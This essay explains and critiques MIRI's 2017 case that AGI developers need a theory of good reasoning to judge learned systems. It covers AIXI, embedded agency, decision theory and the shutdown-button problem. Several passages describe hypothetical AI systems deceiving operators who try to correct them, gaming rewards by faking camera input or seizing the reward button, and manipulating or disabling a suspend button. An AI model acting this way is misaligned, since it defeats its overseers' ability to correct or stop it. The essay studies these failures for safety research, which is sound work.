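# The argument that AGI builders need a theory of good reasoning to judge their designs

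## MIRI's research programme before 2017

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can reason across most domains at least as well as people. In 2017 several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that AGI builders need a theory of good reasoning, meaning a general account of what it is to form beliefs and choose actions well, including with limited computing power. They had in mind learned systems, whose way of thinking comes from training rather than being written by hand. They argued that without such a theory, developers can't tell whether a learned system's thinking deserves trust, or which safety proposals are making progress. Many machine learning researchers doubted that the theory would fit the systems people would actually build, or that anyone would need it. MIRI calls its research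 towards the theory highly reliable agent design (HRAD). *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) ranks HRAD among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

### The Agent Foundations agenda

The programme's founding document is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a technical agenda by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014). It starts from the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A machine smarter than people would therefore have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to deceive operators who might try to correct it. An aligned system is one that pursues what its operators or humanity intend, and no other goals that matter on a large scale.

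Soares and Fallenstein divide alignment into three tasks: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, working out how to specify goals worth having, and keeping the agent cooperative while its programmers fix their inevitable mistakes. The first task, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), fills most of the agenda because they thought it offered the most problems that researchers could start on immediately. The wider field of mathematical and philosophical work on idealised agents is now called agent foundations.

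MIRI left out problems that plenty of people were already working on, such as program verification, even though it matters a great deal for reliable software. It also left out problems that future AI systems could safely solve. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, but nobody should ask a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers to design the safeguards against deception.

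In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argue that builders of smarter-than-human systems need a formal understanding as well as thorough tests. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and mutates candidate designs) to find a circuit that oscillates. One solution turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would not have discovered this solution by testing designs on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that builders need a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why this particular system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but HRAD is an attempt to state the problem beforehand.

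### Unlimited computing power first

MIRI had no smarter-than-human machine to study, so it needed another way to find problems. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) says to look for problems we still couldn't solve if the task were much easier. He imagines someone who has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows what program that person should run, so Soares argues that computing power can't be the only thing missing.

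Many AI tasks pass this test. One example is an indestructible box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a programmer could treat every possible program (up to some size) as a hypothesis about the box, keep the ones that fit its behaviour so far, and give the answers that those programs predict will score best. This method is far too slow to use, but it does solve the task, and practical computer vision is the search for a solution that needs less computing power.

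The diamond problem isn't at that stage. Each hypothesis in the brute-force method is a program that the machine can run to predict its sensor readings but can't inspect to count carbon atoms. Any method of identifying carbon atoms must also keep working after the machine learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

Soares's favourite precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax. He was right, since a person sat inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line of play ended in a win, a loss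 or a draw. Then it would work backwards, assuming that each player picks the best option at every turn. The full tree of moves is far too big to compute, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, never computed it. Still, trees and backtracking are the ideas behind practical chess programs, and a programmer with only Poe's ideas would not have known what calculation a good shortcut should approximate.

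Alan Turing and Alonzo Church similarly worked out a general theory of what machines can compute before anyone had the machines, and it proved useful once the machines arrived. Bayesian probability theory, which Andrey Kolmogorov helped put on firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes, gave AI designers a way to reason about uncertain beliefs. Although nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, a designer who knows what a prior is (the probability a system gives a claim before seeing evidence) can look for claims whose prior is zero, which the system can never learn.

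Soares chose these cases because they worked, so they give little idea of how often the method fails. Readers also disputed an example he added in the comments, Judea Pearl's work on graphical models of probability. Soares said it had replaced a class of ad hoc rules from the expert systems of the 1970s. A commenter replied that it had replaced them in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were used in the rest.

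### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

For intelligence in general, the closest thing to Shannon's solution comes in two parts, one for prediction and one for action.

Ray Solomonoff supplied the prediction part in 1964. An agent watches a stream of ones and zeros and must guess the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the stream. A program n bits long starts with weight 2^(−n), so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. This formalizes Ockham's razor by favouring simpler hypotheses. After each bit, the agent discards every program that got it wrong. Its probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict a 1. Solomonoff proved that if any computable probability rule generates the stream, these predictions converge on the true probabilities.

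Marcus Hutter added action in 2000, with an agent called AIXI. On every turn the environment sends AIXI an observation and a numerical reward, and AIXI sends back an action. It keeps Solomonoff's weighted list of programs, each now a possible environment. It looks a fixed number of turns ahead, works out the expected reward of every possible sequence of actions, and performs the first action of the best sequence. Shane Legg and Hutter later built a measure of intelligence on the same pattern:

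score of agent A = sum over all environments M of 2^(−length of M) × (total reward A collects in M)

MIRI's researchers admired Hutter's AIXI. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) grants that if real agents faced the problem Hutter described, building a smarter-than-human system would come down to approximating AIXI. The researchers did not much mind that AIXI is uncomputable and so cannot be run. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* states that answers to the puzzles it discusses don't need to be runnable.

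MIRI's researchers were bothered that AIXI stands outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of the same problems, explains this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy is playing real life, and her own brain is one of the objects in it. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but we have no comparable theory of agents like Emmy. Hutter himself now describes the original AIXI in much the same way. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Wyeth call it a Cartesian dualist and use the same comparison with a video game.

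AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Soares gives a simpler example, the Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one honestly, or do a very long calculation that cracks the box open and gets all ten. But computation produces heat, and a thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. Hutter's framework can't express this game because its environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to the computation behind them.

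MIRI also worried about how agents would pursue rewards. If a very capable AIXI-like agent is rewarded whenever its camera shows smiling faces, a good strategy is to put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and guard it. If people hold the reward button, a good strategy is to keep them happy until the agent can take the button away.

By 2015, MIRI had a partial solution to the problem of AIXI's place in the world. Its researchers let the agent's hypotheses include programs with access to a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that puts the agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability, so the agent's world can contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

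The sceptics also found fault with AIXI. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy and had serious doubts about HRAD, agreed with most of MIRI's complaints about AIXI and Solomonoff induction. Kaj Sotala, commenting under *MIRI's Approach*, objected to the idealisation itself. He argued that a machine with limited computing power has no single true model of the world and instead switches between rough and detailed models as the situation demands. He concluded that the puzzle of finding carbon atoms in the one true model may come from thinking about AIXI.

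### The four problem areas

HRAD takes up the places where these theories give out.

Realistic world-models come first in the agenda. Solomonoff's agent can learn any computable world because it is larger than all of them, but an agent that is part of the world it models cannot be larger than that world. Limiting the programs the agent considers doesn't solve this. Suppose it considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. Working through all of them takes the agent more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains the agent also needs more than t steps and is not among those it considers. As Soares observes, the agent gives zero probability to its own existence. MIRI wanted a replacement that would specify which worlds could contain a given reasoner, how to weigh them by simplicity, and how to score the reasoner's predictions when the world can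 alter the reasoner.

Decision theory asks which available action is best. The usual method is to imagine taking each action and pick the one with the best outcome, but a deterministic program will in fact take only one, so the theory has to define what "would happen" if it took the others. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a program plays an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection, so both programs defect and do worse than if they had cooperated. Yet the copy is bound to make the same move, so the only real possibilities are that both cooperate or both defect. A good theory should take this into account, but it is hard to define what counts as a copy,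 since the other player might run the same algorithm in another programming language or match the first player's moves only 98% of the time.

Self-knowledge can cause stranger problems. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. The agent knows its own source code and looks for proofs about what will happen. If it can prove that taking the five yields more money than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The problem arises from the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0."

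If a proof of the statement exists, the agent finds it and takes the five dollars. Both halves of the statement are then true, the second because in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" can also prove the thing itself. The statement is therefore provable, and an agent with enough time to search will find a proof and take the five dollars, so giving it more time doesn't fix the problem.

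Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. The agenda's example is a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows, so it can't describe someone who has the complete blueprint and still can't say where the ball will come out. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, gives another example. After seeing enough digits of pi, a sensible reasoner should think a far-off digit as likely to be 5 as 3, even though the digit is already determined. MIRI wanted a method that recognized patterns like this and also respected logical relations between claims, but the simple methods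 for each were incompatible. Logical induction, which MIRI's researchers found in 2016, was their method for doing both.

The last area, Vingean reflection, is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and concerns agents that build or become smarter agents. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would be harder to verify, because a good general comes up with moves that nobody listed beforehand. An agent designing a smarter successor has the same problem. If it could work out everything the successor would do, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The agent therefore needs some general reason to trust its successor, and the natural one is that the successor reasons much as the agent does and the agent's own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem is again an obstacle. If a formal system includes the principle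 that everything it can prove is true, it can prove any statement, including contradictions. Soares and Fallenstein had partial solutions in toy models but no general solution.

MIRI did not expect AI systems to be theorem provers, despite all the logic in its research. Replying to outside reviews of MIRI's papers that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, Soares wrote that practical advanced systems will almost certainly not be logic-based. MIRI used logic because mathematics has no better tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". Soares wanted to use it to understand reasoners that can't work out everything their knowledge implies, including people and neural networks.

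### Prosaic alignment

By 2016 MIRI also had a second agenda, closer to the AI that companies were building, with eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems (Taylor, 2016). In a public question-and-answer session that October, MIRI (2016) said its researchers divided their time between the two agendas. Soares attributed the change to new colleagues with their own views and denied that the strategy had shifted much. He was pleased with how the older programme was going, and counted logical induction as serious progress on two of its five big open problems, maybe three.

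In November 2016, Paul Christiano set out the position that MIRI's critics would build on. He thought people might build what he called prosaic AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour but takes no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works to build. Researchers would use familiar learning methods with much more computing power and data. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AGI of this kind, without waiting for new insight into intelligence. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, and thought it considerably more likely if AGI came soon.

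Christiano did not find this reassuring. Developers would most likely train such a system by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to earn more of some reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to calculate "what people want". He imagined an automated company that maximises its profit. While it is weak, its shareholders and the law can restrain it. A much more powerful one could extort and manipulate people or influence government policy, and its owners would have no ready way to make it serve their interests. But he thought researchers could start work on the problem at once. Existing ideas for alignment depended little on the engineering details still to come, so having a finished AGI to study would speed up the work without changing its nature. Even an AGI that depended on some new insight would probably use many of the same techniques.

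Christiano knew that some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that a much deeper understanding of intelligence was the most likely route to an aligned system. He thought the evidence for this view was weak. Soares described the disagreement as being about how hard alignment is for people who lack a correct, principled understanding of how a system does its abstract reasoning. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought people were unlikely to have that understanding by default. Soares saw no disagreement there, though he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed readers to a post on why OpenAI researcher Christiano and MIRI were taking different paths, and to a new post by Jessica Taylor on the motivations for HRAD.

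## 2017: the argument step by step

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote both posts in January 2017. One is about whether "messy" AI, found by training or brute-force search, can be aligned. The other gives the case for HRAD, and came out of conversations with Soares and with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Because people at MIRI disagreed with one another, Taylor put "MIRI" in quotation marks and used it for the views that Soares, Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky shared.

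Soares supplied most of the rest of the argument. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, the text of a talk at Google, Soares (2017) explained why he expected trained systems to end up with the wrong goals. Later that year, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) summarised MIRI's case before criticising it, and Soares restated the case in the comments in July.

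Nobody at MIRI published the whole argument as a single list. Pieced together from these sources, it goes like this:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of the world will be good at consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing them with a goal. Taylor gives this as MIRI's starting point.
2. On the path AI research is taking, this reasoning will arise inside trained parts of the system, and the designers won't understand how it works. This is Taylor's too.
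3. Reasoning that arises this way will probably serve some goal other than the one the designers intended. Taylor and Soares both make this claim.
4. A system can do well in training and still have the wrong goal. Soares argues for this in his talk.
5. So developers need to know why the system does what it does. Soares wants them to be able to look inside and check which goal it is pursuing.
6. If the system approximated an idealised algorithm for good reasoning, developers would know why it acts as it does. Taylor adds that it is hard to imagine what else could tell them.
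7. Therefore developers who lack a theory of good reasoning can't tell whether a learned system's thinking deserves trust.

A shorter argument is about alignment research, not the finished system:

8. Researchers often need basic theory to tell whether they are getting closer to solving a problem. Soares wrote this in his reply to Dewey.
9. Alignment has no such theory yet. Soares made this point in the talk.
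10. Therefore developers can't tell which alignment proposals are making progress.

Both conclusions are stronger than anything Soares wrote. His claim was that alignment would be much harder without the theory.

### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

Taylor calls reasoning "top-level" when the system does it in a way its designers understand. The top-level algorithms may produce parts that also reason. Taylor calls their reasoning "subsystem" reasoning if the designers don't know what algorithm those parts are running.

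AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, uses Monte Carlo tree search at the top level, which tries out promising lines of play and tracks how well each one goes. It also plays against itself, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts its neural networks to improve their answers. DeepMind's engineers could explain all of this. But one of the networks, the policy network, looks at a board and suggests moves, and nobody wrote down how it should pick them. It might be doing something like predicting what each move leads to, but an engineer can know exactly how DeepMind trained the network and still not know whether it does this.

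Taylor thought the top level still explained most of AlphaGo's performance. She worried more about systems where it wouldn't, and her extreme example was Solomonoff induction. Its top level is a simple rule that keeps the programs that fit the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. But some of those programs contain simulated reasoners. A clever enough reasoner can predict the data well, so that its program is kept, and later skew its predictions to serve its own goals. Taylor expected reasoners like this to take over if the method ran with enough computing power. She expected much the same from a system that learns to play video games by breeding the policies that score highest.

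This example gives reason to doubt that theory alone will make a system trustworthy. Solomonoff induction is about as well-defined as a theory of prediction can be, yet by Taylor's account it ends up containing reasoning that nobody understands. HRAD therefore included a search for a "benign universal prior", a way of weighting hypotheses that such reasoners couldn't exploit.

### How the wrong goal gets in

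People can predict what other people will do, carry out plans that take years, and build up money or skills for later use. Taylor called this sort of ability good consequentialist reasoning, and the AI systems of January 2017 didn't have it. She said MIRI was concerned about the first systems capable of a "pivotal act", MIRI's term for an action with a huge and lasting effect on the world.

She set out the concern in five steps. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will use good consequentialist reasoning. AI research on its current path won't produce that reasoning at the top level. So the reasoning will be in subsystems instead. Reasoning that arises in a subsystem comes with a goal that is in some sense random and won't match human interests. These first systems will therefore have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

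Taylor's main evidence that the good reasoning wouldn't be at the top level was that nobody had a theory of good reasoning even in principle, and theory usually lags behind practice. She also saw a reason for hope in AlphaGo, whose tree search already handles a bit of logical uncertainty without any full theory. It estimates how lines of play will turn out when computing them would take too long. Future algorithms might handle more in the same way and stay just as easy to understand. Taylor reported that MIRI had a strong intuition that this wouldn't happen, and that she was somewhat confused about the details. Cotton-Barratt could imagine it going either way, but found neither story compelling.

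Soares supported the claim about goals with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" human brains on one simple criterion, passing on genes. People ended up caring about love, justice, good food and many other things that used to go along with passing on genes, and they now use birth control. Soares expected something similar if developers apply gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to a black box until it gets very good at some objective. By default, the system's goal would closely match the objective in training but differ sharply from it in some new environments or when the system has many more options.

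The trouble can also start in a small part of a system. Soares imagined a system that has a limited overall task but contains a process for making the best use of memory. If that process pursues its objective without limit, the system may be dangerous even though its overall task is safe.

Cotton-Barratt would have expected selection to push a system's goal towards something reasonable in many cases, but the Solomonoff example surprised him and left him less sure. Taylor replied that selection doesn't constrain the goal much, because agents with very different final goals will do many of the same useful things to achieve them. An agent that wants to be helpful and an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips both have reason to do well in training. She still thought it possible, though unlikely, that goals would match a task if an agent's reproduction depended directly on how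 well it did the task.

Evolution shows that a search can produce intelligence whose goals differ from the criterion behind the search. It is weaker evidence that this will happen by default, because it is only one case and a developer can watch and redirect training in ways that natural selection could not.

### Would the first powerful systems reason generally?

Cotton-Barratt found the starting point hardest to accept. He expected the first systems capable of pivotal acts to reason about consequences only within certain domains. AlphaGo, in a sense, reasons about the consequences of moves, but it has no conception of consequences in the physical world. He didn't think this removed the danger, since a domain might be broad enough for a misbehaving system to do a lot of damage. But it made him think limiting a system's domain was a promising approach.

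Taylor was somewhat sceptical of this premise too. She thought it depended on how much of an edge general reasoning would give an AI project, and on how much of an edge safe projects would have over unsafe ones, perhaps through having more resources. One alternative she listed was to let people do the general reasoning and use AI systems as tools. She worried that this would take a lot of human labour and work less well than an AI system that could do the reasoning itself.

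Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that there might never be a single system capable of a pivotal act. There could instead be several systems that would cause a catastrophe if they all worked towards the same bad goal, but not necessarily if their goals differed. Taylor agreed that the idea of a pivotal act makes most sense if one system gets far ahead of the rest.

Another commenter asked why the argument needed the premise, since the later steps seem to work just as well for a system whose reasoning is narrow or flawed. That seems right, so Cotton-Barratt's doubt weakens the prediction of catastrophe more than the claim about judging systems. A narrow system can also contain reasoning that its designers don't understand. Misjudging it would probably do less harm, and developers could test it more thoroughly, but they still couldn't tell from good test results what it was aiming at.

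### Why good results aren't enough

Taylor's posts help explain why developers can't check everything a system does, and so can't ignore how it thinks. She defines a "learning problem" as a task where people could score the system's output with less than about two weeks of work. Many important tasks don't fit this definition. For example, scientists make predictions about distant galaxies that they can't check directly, and people trust those predictions because the reasoning behind them has worked elsewhere.

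An AI system would need the same ability to transfer good rules of reasoning to tasks without quick feedback. Taylor thought developers might get this ability by brute force, searching for agents that do well on small tasks and hoping that they generalise to large ones. But an agent that does well on the small tasks could have the wrong goal, and developers would have no score on the large tasks to help them detect it. She considered this point particularly important and noted that Christiano mostly agreed.

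Another of Soares's worries about relying on tests was that some parts of a smarter-than-human system have to work the first time anyone really uses it. He compared these parts to the antenna, receiver and update code on a space probe, which must all work for NASA to fix the probe's software remotely. A capable system might also give its developers misleading evidence. In July, his list of failures that MIRI could foresee included a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers because their false beliefs would help it reach its objective.

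### Explaining a program by an idealised algorithm

MIRI responded by looking for what Taylor calls "cognitive reductions". Someone who is confused about a subject can often resolve the confusion by working out what algorithm in their own head would produce it. Her example is free will. She thinks the philosopher Daniel Dennett found such an explanation, and that most other discussion of free will stays confused because it lacks one. Something that looks messy or subjective may follow simple principles that nobody has discovered yet.

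Taylor thought that mainstream AI research tends to hide confusion instead of resolving it. Suppose researchers train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true. If it works, it must be dealing with logical uncertainty somehow, but the researchers have learned very little about logical uncertainty because the method is hidden inside the network.

Taylor's example of a successful reduction is minimax, the method Shannon described for chess. She says someone could in principle have discovered it by observing what goes on in people's heads when they play games.

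Suppose a program has two possible moves. After move A, the opponent can choose between replies that leave the program with a score of 9 or 1. After move B, the choice is between 4 and 5. Minimax gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 4, so the program plays B. Someone who knows minimax can explain why the program passed up a possible 9, because a good opponent would never allow it. They could have reached the same decision by the same steps. If the program plays A instead, they might suspect that its search missed the bad reply or that it is maximising something other than the score.

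Now suppose a trained network plays B. Its developers can say that training favoured moves like this one, which is true but doesn't explain much. The network may have compared the opponent's replies, or it may have learned a rule of thumb that happens to produce B in positions like this. The two methods could lead to the same moves throughout training but different moves in an unfamiliar position.

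MIRI hoped to do for intelligence in general what minimax does for games. If a system approximated an idealised algorithm for good reasoning, its designers could say that it took an action for the same reason an idealised person would. Without that explanation, Taylor wrote, it would be "pretty weird" to think the AI was aligned. The designers would need a very different explanation, and she found it hard to imagine one.

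Even if HRAD produced a complete story of this kind, it wouldn't solve all of alignment. Minimax maximizes whatever score the programmer gives it, including a badly chosen one. Taylor says that top-level reasoning must still be directed at the right objective.

### Must a powerful system contain a simple core?

Taylor's post described MIRI as hoping that good reasoning has a simple core that theoretical research could discover and that matters for what AI systems can do. Soares replied in the comments that he did think good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, but he didn't think developers had to understand it to build a powerful system. He would have been much less worried if they had to, since nobody could then build such a system by accident. He expected systems built without that understanding to be much harder to align, and thought that people who had it would be better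 placed to design systems that reason "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes".

Taylor asked whether Soares at least believed that the simple core must appear somewhere in any highly capable system. Soares found this plausible for the kinds of AGI that people could design, but he wasn't very confident, and his argument didn't depend on it.

A commenter agreed with MIRI that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, but thought this would happen because they would be much better than people at making rapid, step-by-step improvements to AI algorithms, not because they would stumble on a simple core of good reasoning. The commenter expected the result to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple and complete description, and expected interpretability (working out what a model computes from its internal activity) to be hard. Taylor lists a similar intuition among Christiano's, that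 reasoning may be as messy as biology, which has a few large principles such as evolution but where most of the detail doesn't follow from simple rules.

If the commenter is right, a learned system is an even bigger problem for developers than MIRI's argument suggests. They can't understand its reasoning, and a theory of good reasoning won't explain it, because the system does nothing close to what the theory describes. Developers could still use the theory to avoid the pile of hacks and build a different system whose reasoning they could follow, which fits Soares's remark about transparent boxes. But the theory would do little for those who already have a pile of hacks.

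### Soares restates the case in July

By the time Dewey published his post, he and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD. No version persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views, so he gave a simple one instead. Its premises are that advanced AI will have a huge impact, that people may at some point no longer be able to intervene, that designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will make a lot of mistakes, and that even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.

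Soares called this a decent summary but rewrote the part about minor mistakes. He meant mistakes that seem small early in the design process but make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a choice made by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s, who marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can write past the end of the space reserved for it, and decades later this is still a major source of security holes. The choice looked trivial when it was made, but an enormous amount of software depended on it by the time the harm was clear.

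He also toned down the prediction of disaster. He expected any large piece of software to have trivial flaws, and he didn't think AGI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe to be worth running. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working. If a safety-conscious team failed, MIRI thought the most likely reasons were that it never managed to build AGI, or that it built something easily recognisable as misaligned and couldn't fix it in a reasonable time.

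Dewey had taken the case to be mainly about "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody can foresee. Soares gave these less weight. He wanted theory that would help with many failures at once, including those MIRI could already foresee. He worked on logical uncertainty to understand broadly how systems reason, rather than to prevent a particular accident. Any realistic system will have to reason about facts it can't fully work out, and he thought people would need to understand how it does so to direct its reasoning at the right objective. Understanding counterfactuals (what would happen if the system acted differently) might similarly help with deception, unstable goals and extreme solutions that technically satisfy an objective. Designers without this understanding would have to make many key decisions late in development, by guesswork and trial and error.

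This confused Dewey, because Soares had said that MIRI focused on foreseeable failures, then given an example in which no particular failure guided the choice of problem. Soares replied that foreseeable failures shape MIRI's priorities as a whole, even though there usually isn't a simple match between one failure and one research problem. If MIRI expected very different failures, it would work on different problems. This is coherent, but it makes the case difficult to test, because a critic can't show that some other method prevents one failure and conclude that nobody needs the matching piece of theory.

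Soares made the clearest statement about judging research in his first comment, written before this exchange. He wrote that basic theory is often necessary for choosing the right formal tools and for "evaluating whether you're making progress toward a solution". He thought the usefulness of Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's work suggested that AI is the kind of problem where there is basic theory to find.

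### Judging a system

Soares's forecast doesn't fit well with the conclusion that developers can't judge a learned system. In one of the two failures he considers most likely, the team can easily tell that its system is misaligned. Developers who see a system behave badly need no further evidence. The argument is about systems that have behaved well so far, when developers want to know whether to trust them. A commenter under Dewey's post made a similar distinction, saying that fundamental insights might be crucial for having high confidence that an AI system is safe, but perhaps not for building one that is in fact safe.

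One reader of the thread suggested that MIRI's researchers preferred theory because they wanted to bring the risk of catastrophe close to zero, which only mathematics could do. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's staff, denied that this played any role. He said MIRI thought the main alternative, training a system to reason as people do or would approve of, was unlikely to be enough. Since the argument can't rest on an unusually high standard of proof, it has to show that developers couldn't have even ordinary confidence in their designs without a theory of good reasoning.

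The 2017 sources don't show this. Taylor found other explanations hard to imagine, which is a reason for suspicion but falls well short of proof. Bensinger quoted Christiano's impression that MIRI believed it had basically ruled out the easy approaches, for complicated and subtle reasons. Bensinger added that the two sides disagreed about which approaches look easy, and that Soares thought most of the alternatives looked harder than MIRI's own work. Either way, anyone outside those conversations had to take an important premise largely on trust.

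Applying a theory to a particular system also requires knowing what the system is doing. Someone who knows minimax can explain a program written to carry it out. But to tell whether a trained network that plays chess brilliantly uses minimax, they also need some way to find out what the network computes. Soares wanted developers to be able to "crack open the hood" and see whether the system's internal targets matched the ones they were training it for. He added that standard research on algorithmic transparency wasn't addressing this problem, and that "understanding" was a better word for what he meant, which was insight into what kind of cognitive work the system is doing and how that work relates to its goals.

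On the most reasonable reading, developers would use the theory to decide what to look for in a system, and would need other tools to find it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for HRAD on the grounds that it would let people predict the behaviour of any agent, including one built from black-box machine learning. The premises support the claim that trusting a learned system is harder without a theory of good reasoning. They don't show that it's impossible without one, or that having the theory would be enough.

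### Judging a proposal

The argument about proposals is less developed but in some ways stronger. In his talk, Soares said that researchers working to make AI more capable had good frameworks, techniques and metrics, and at least a general sense of what progress looked like. He said alignment researchers could list some things they wanted, but hadn't yet developed their first formal frameworks or metrics.

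His test of unlimited computing power supported the same conclusion. He couldn't say how to make a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, however large the computer. He could write a program, though, along the lines of AIXI, that powerfully changed the world in no particular direction. He concluded that people were less confused about capabilities than about alignment. MIRI wanted to formalise the basic ideas so that engineering decisions wouldn't depend on clever verbal arguments with subtle mistakes.

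His best example is a button for suspending an AI system. Suppose a robot's job is to fill a cauldron. An obvious proposal is to score it on filling the cauldron while the button is off, and on being suspended once someone presses it. But the robot will then try to get someone to press the button if being suspended is the easier way to score well, and try to prevent that if filling the cauldron is easier.

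A natural repair is to adjust the scores so that the robot expects to do equally well either way. Let p be the probability that someone presses the button, and V the score the robot expects if nobody does. The adjustment makes its expected score after a press equal to V as well, so its overall expectation is:

p × V + (1 − p) × V = V

The robot now has no reason to interfere with the button. But p no longer appears in the calculation, so the robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It would approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. Soares wanted a system that would also protect its operators' ability to switch it off, but MIRI hadn't found a method that met all his conditions.

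A line of algebra shows the flaw in the repair, which sounds sensible when described in words. This is good evidence that formal theory can help researchers judge a proposal. But the theory used here is ordinary expected value, which researchers had long before HRAD, so they could reject the proposal without first finding a complete account of good reasoning. The result also applies to systems that maximise an expected score, so applying it to a trained network requires showing that the network does something similar.

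Capabilities research also shows that a field can measure progress without this kind of theory. By MIRI's own account, nobody had a theory of good reasoning in 2017, yet everyone could see that Go programs were improving because they won more games. Alignment is harder to measure because its most important tasks have no easy, reliable score, so theory would have to make up for that. Soares had conceded in *MIRI's Approach* that AI designers without probability theory could probably have got pretty far with half-formed substitutes, though he expected them to have a harder time making their algorithms reliable. In July he wrote that theory is "often" necessary, which is too weak to support the conclusion that AGI builders can't judge their designs without it.

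A reader who accepts the argument might still not work on HRAD. Taylor wrote that nobody had yet argued cleanly that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to study good reasoning. Someone could instead think about how to train systems that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. She said MIRI based its choice of problems mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

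## Judging a design by a theory and building the theory into the system

If someone finished a theory of good reasoning, developers could use it to judge a system by checking its beliefs and choices against the theory, however the system reached them. They could also build the theory into the system by writing a program that reasons by the theory's methods or a workable approximation of them.

Ethics has a similar distinction between the standard for judging actions and the method for choosing them. A utilitarian believes that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, but may still advise people to choose by simple rules, such as keeping their promises, because nobody has time to add up everyone's welfare before each decision.

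The 2017 argument requires a theory only for judging designs, since its conclusions are about what developers can tell about them. Developers could use the theory as a standard even if it were too slow for an AI system to run, or if companies built something else. If an AI system had to run the theory, a critic could dismiss the whole project on either ground.

### What people at MIRI wanted

The clearest statement is Bensinger's 2018 *Comment on decision theory*. He wrote that MIRI was working on decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination pointed to gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not because it wanted to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic". He compared building AGI without that understanding to building a machine that reasons about probabilities without understanding probability theory. The builders might succeed, but developers who don't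 understand the kind of reasoning they are building have little to guide them when they design, inspect and repair the system.

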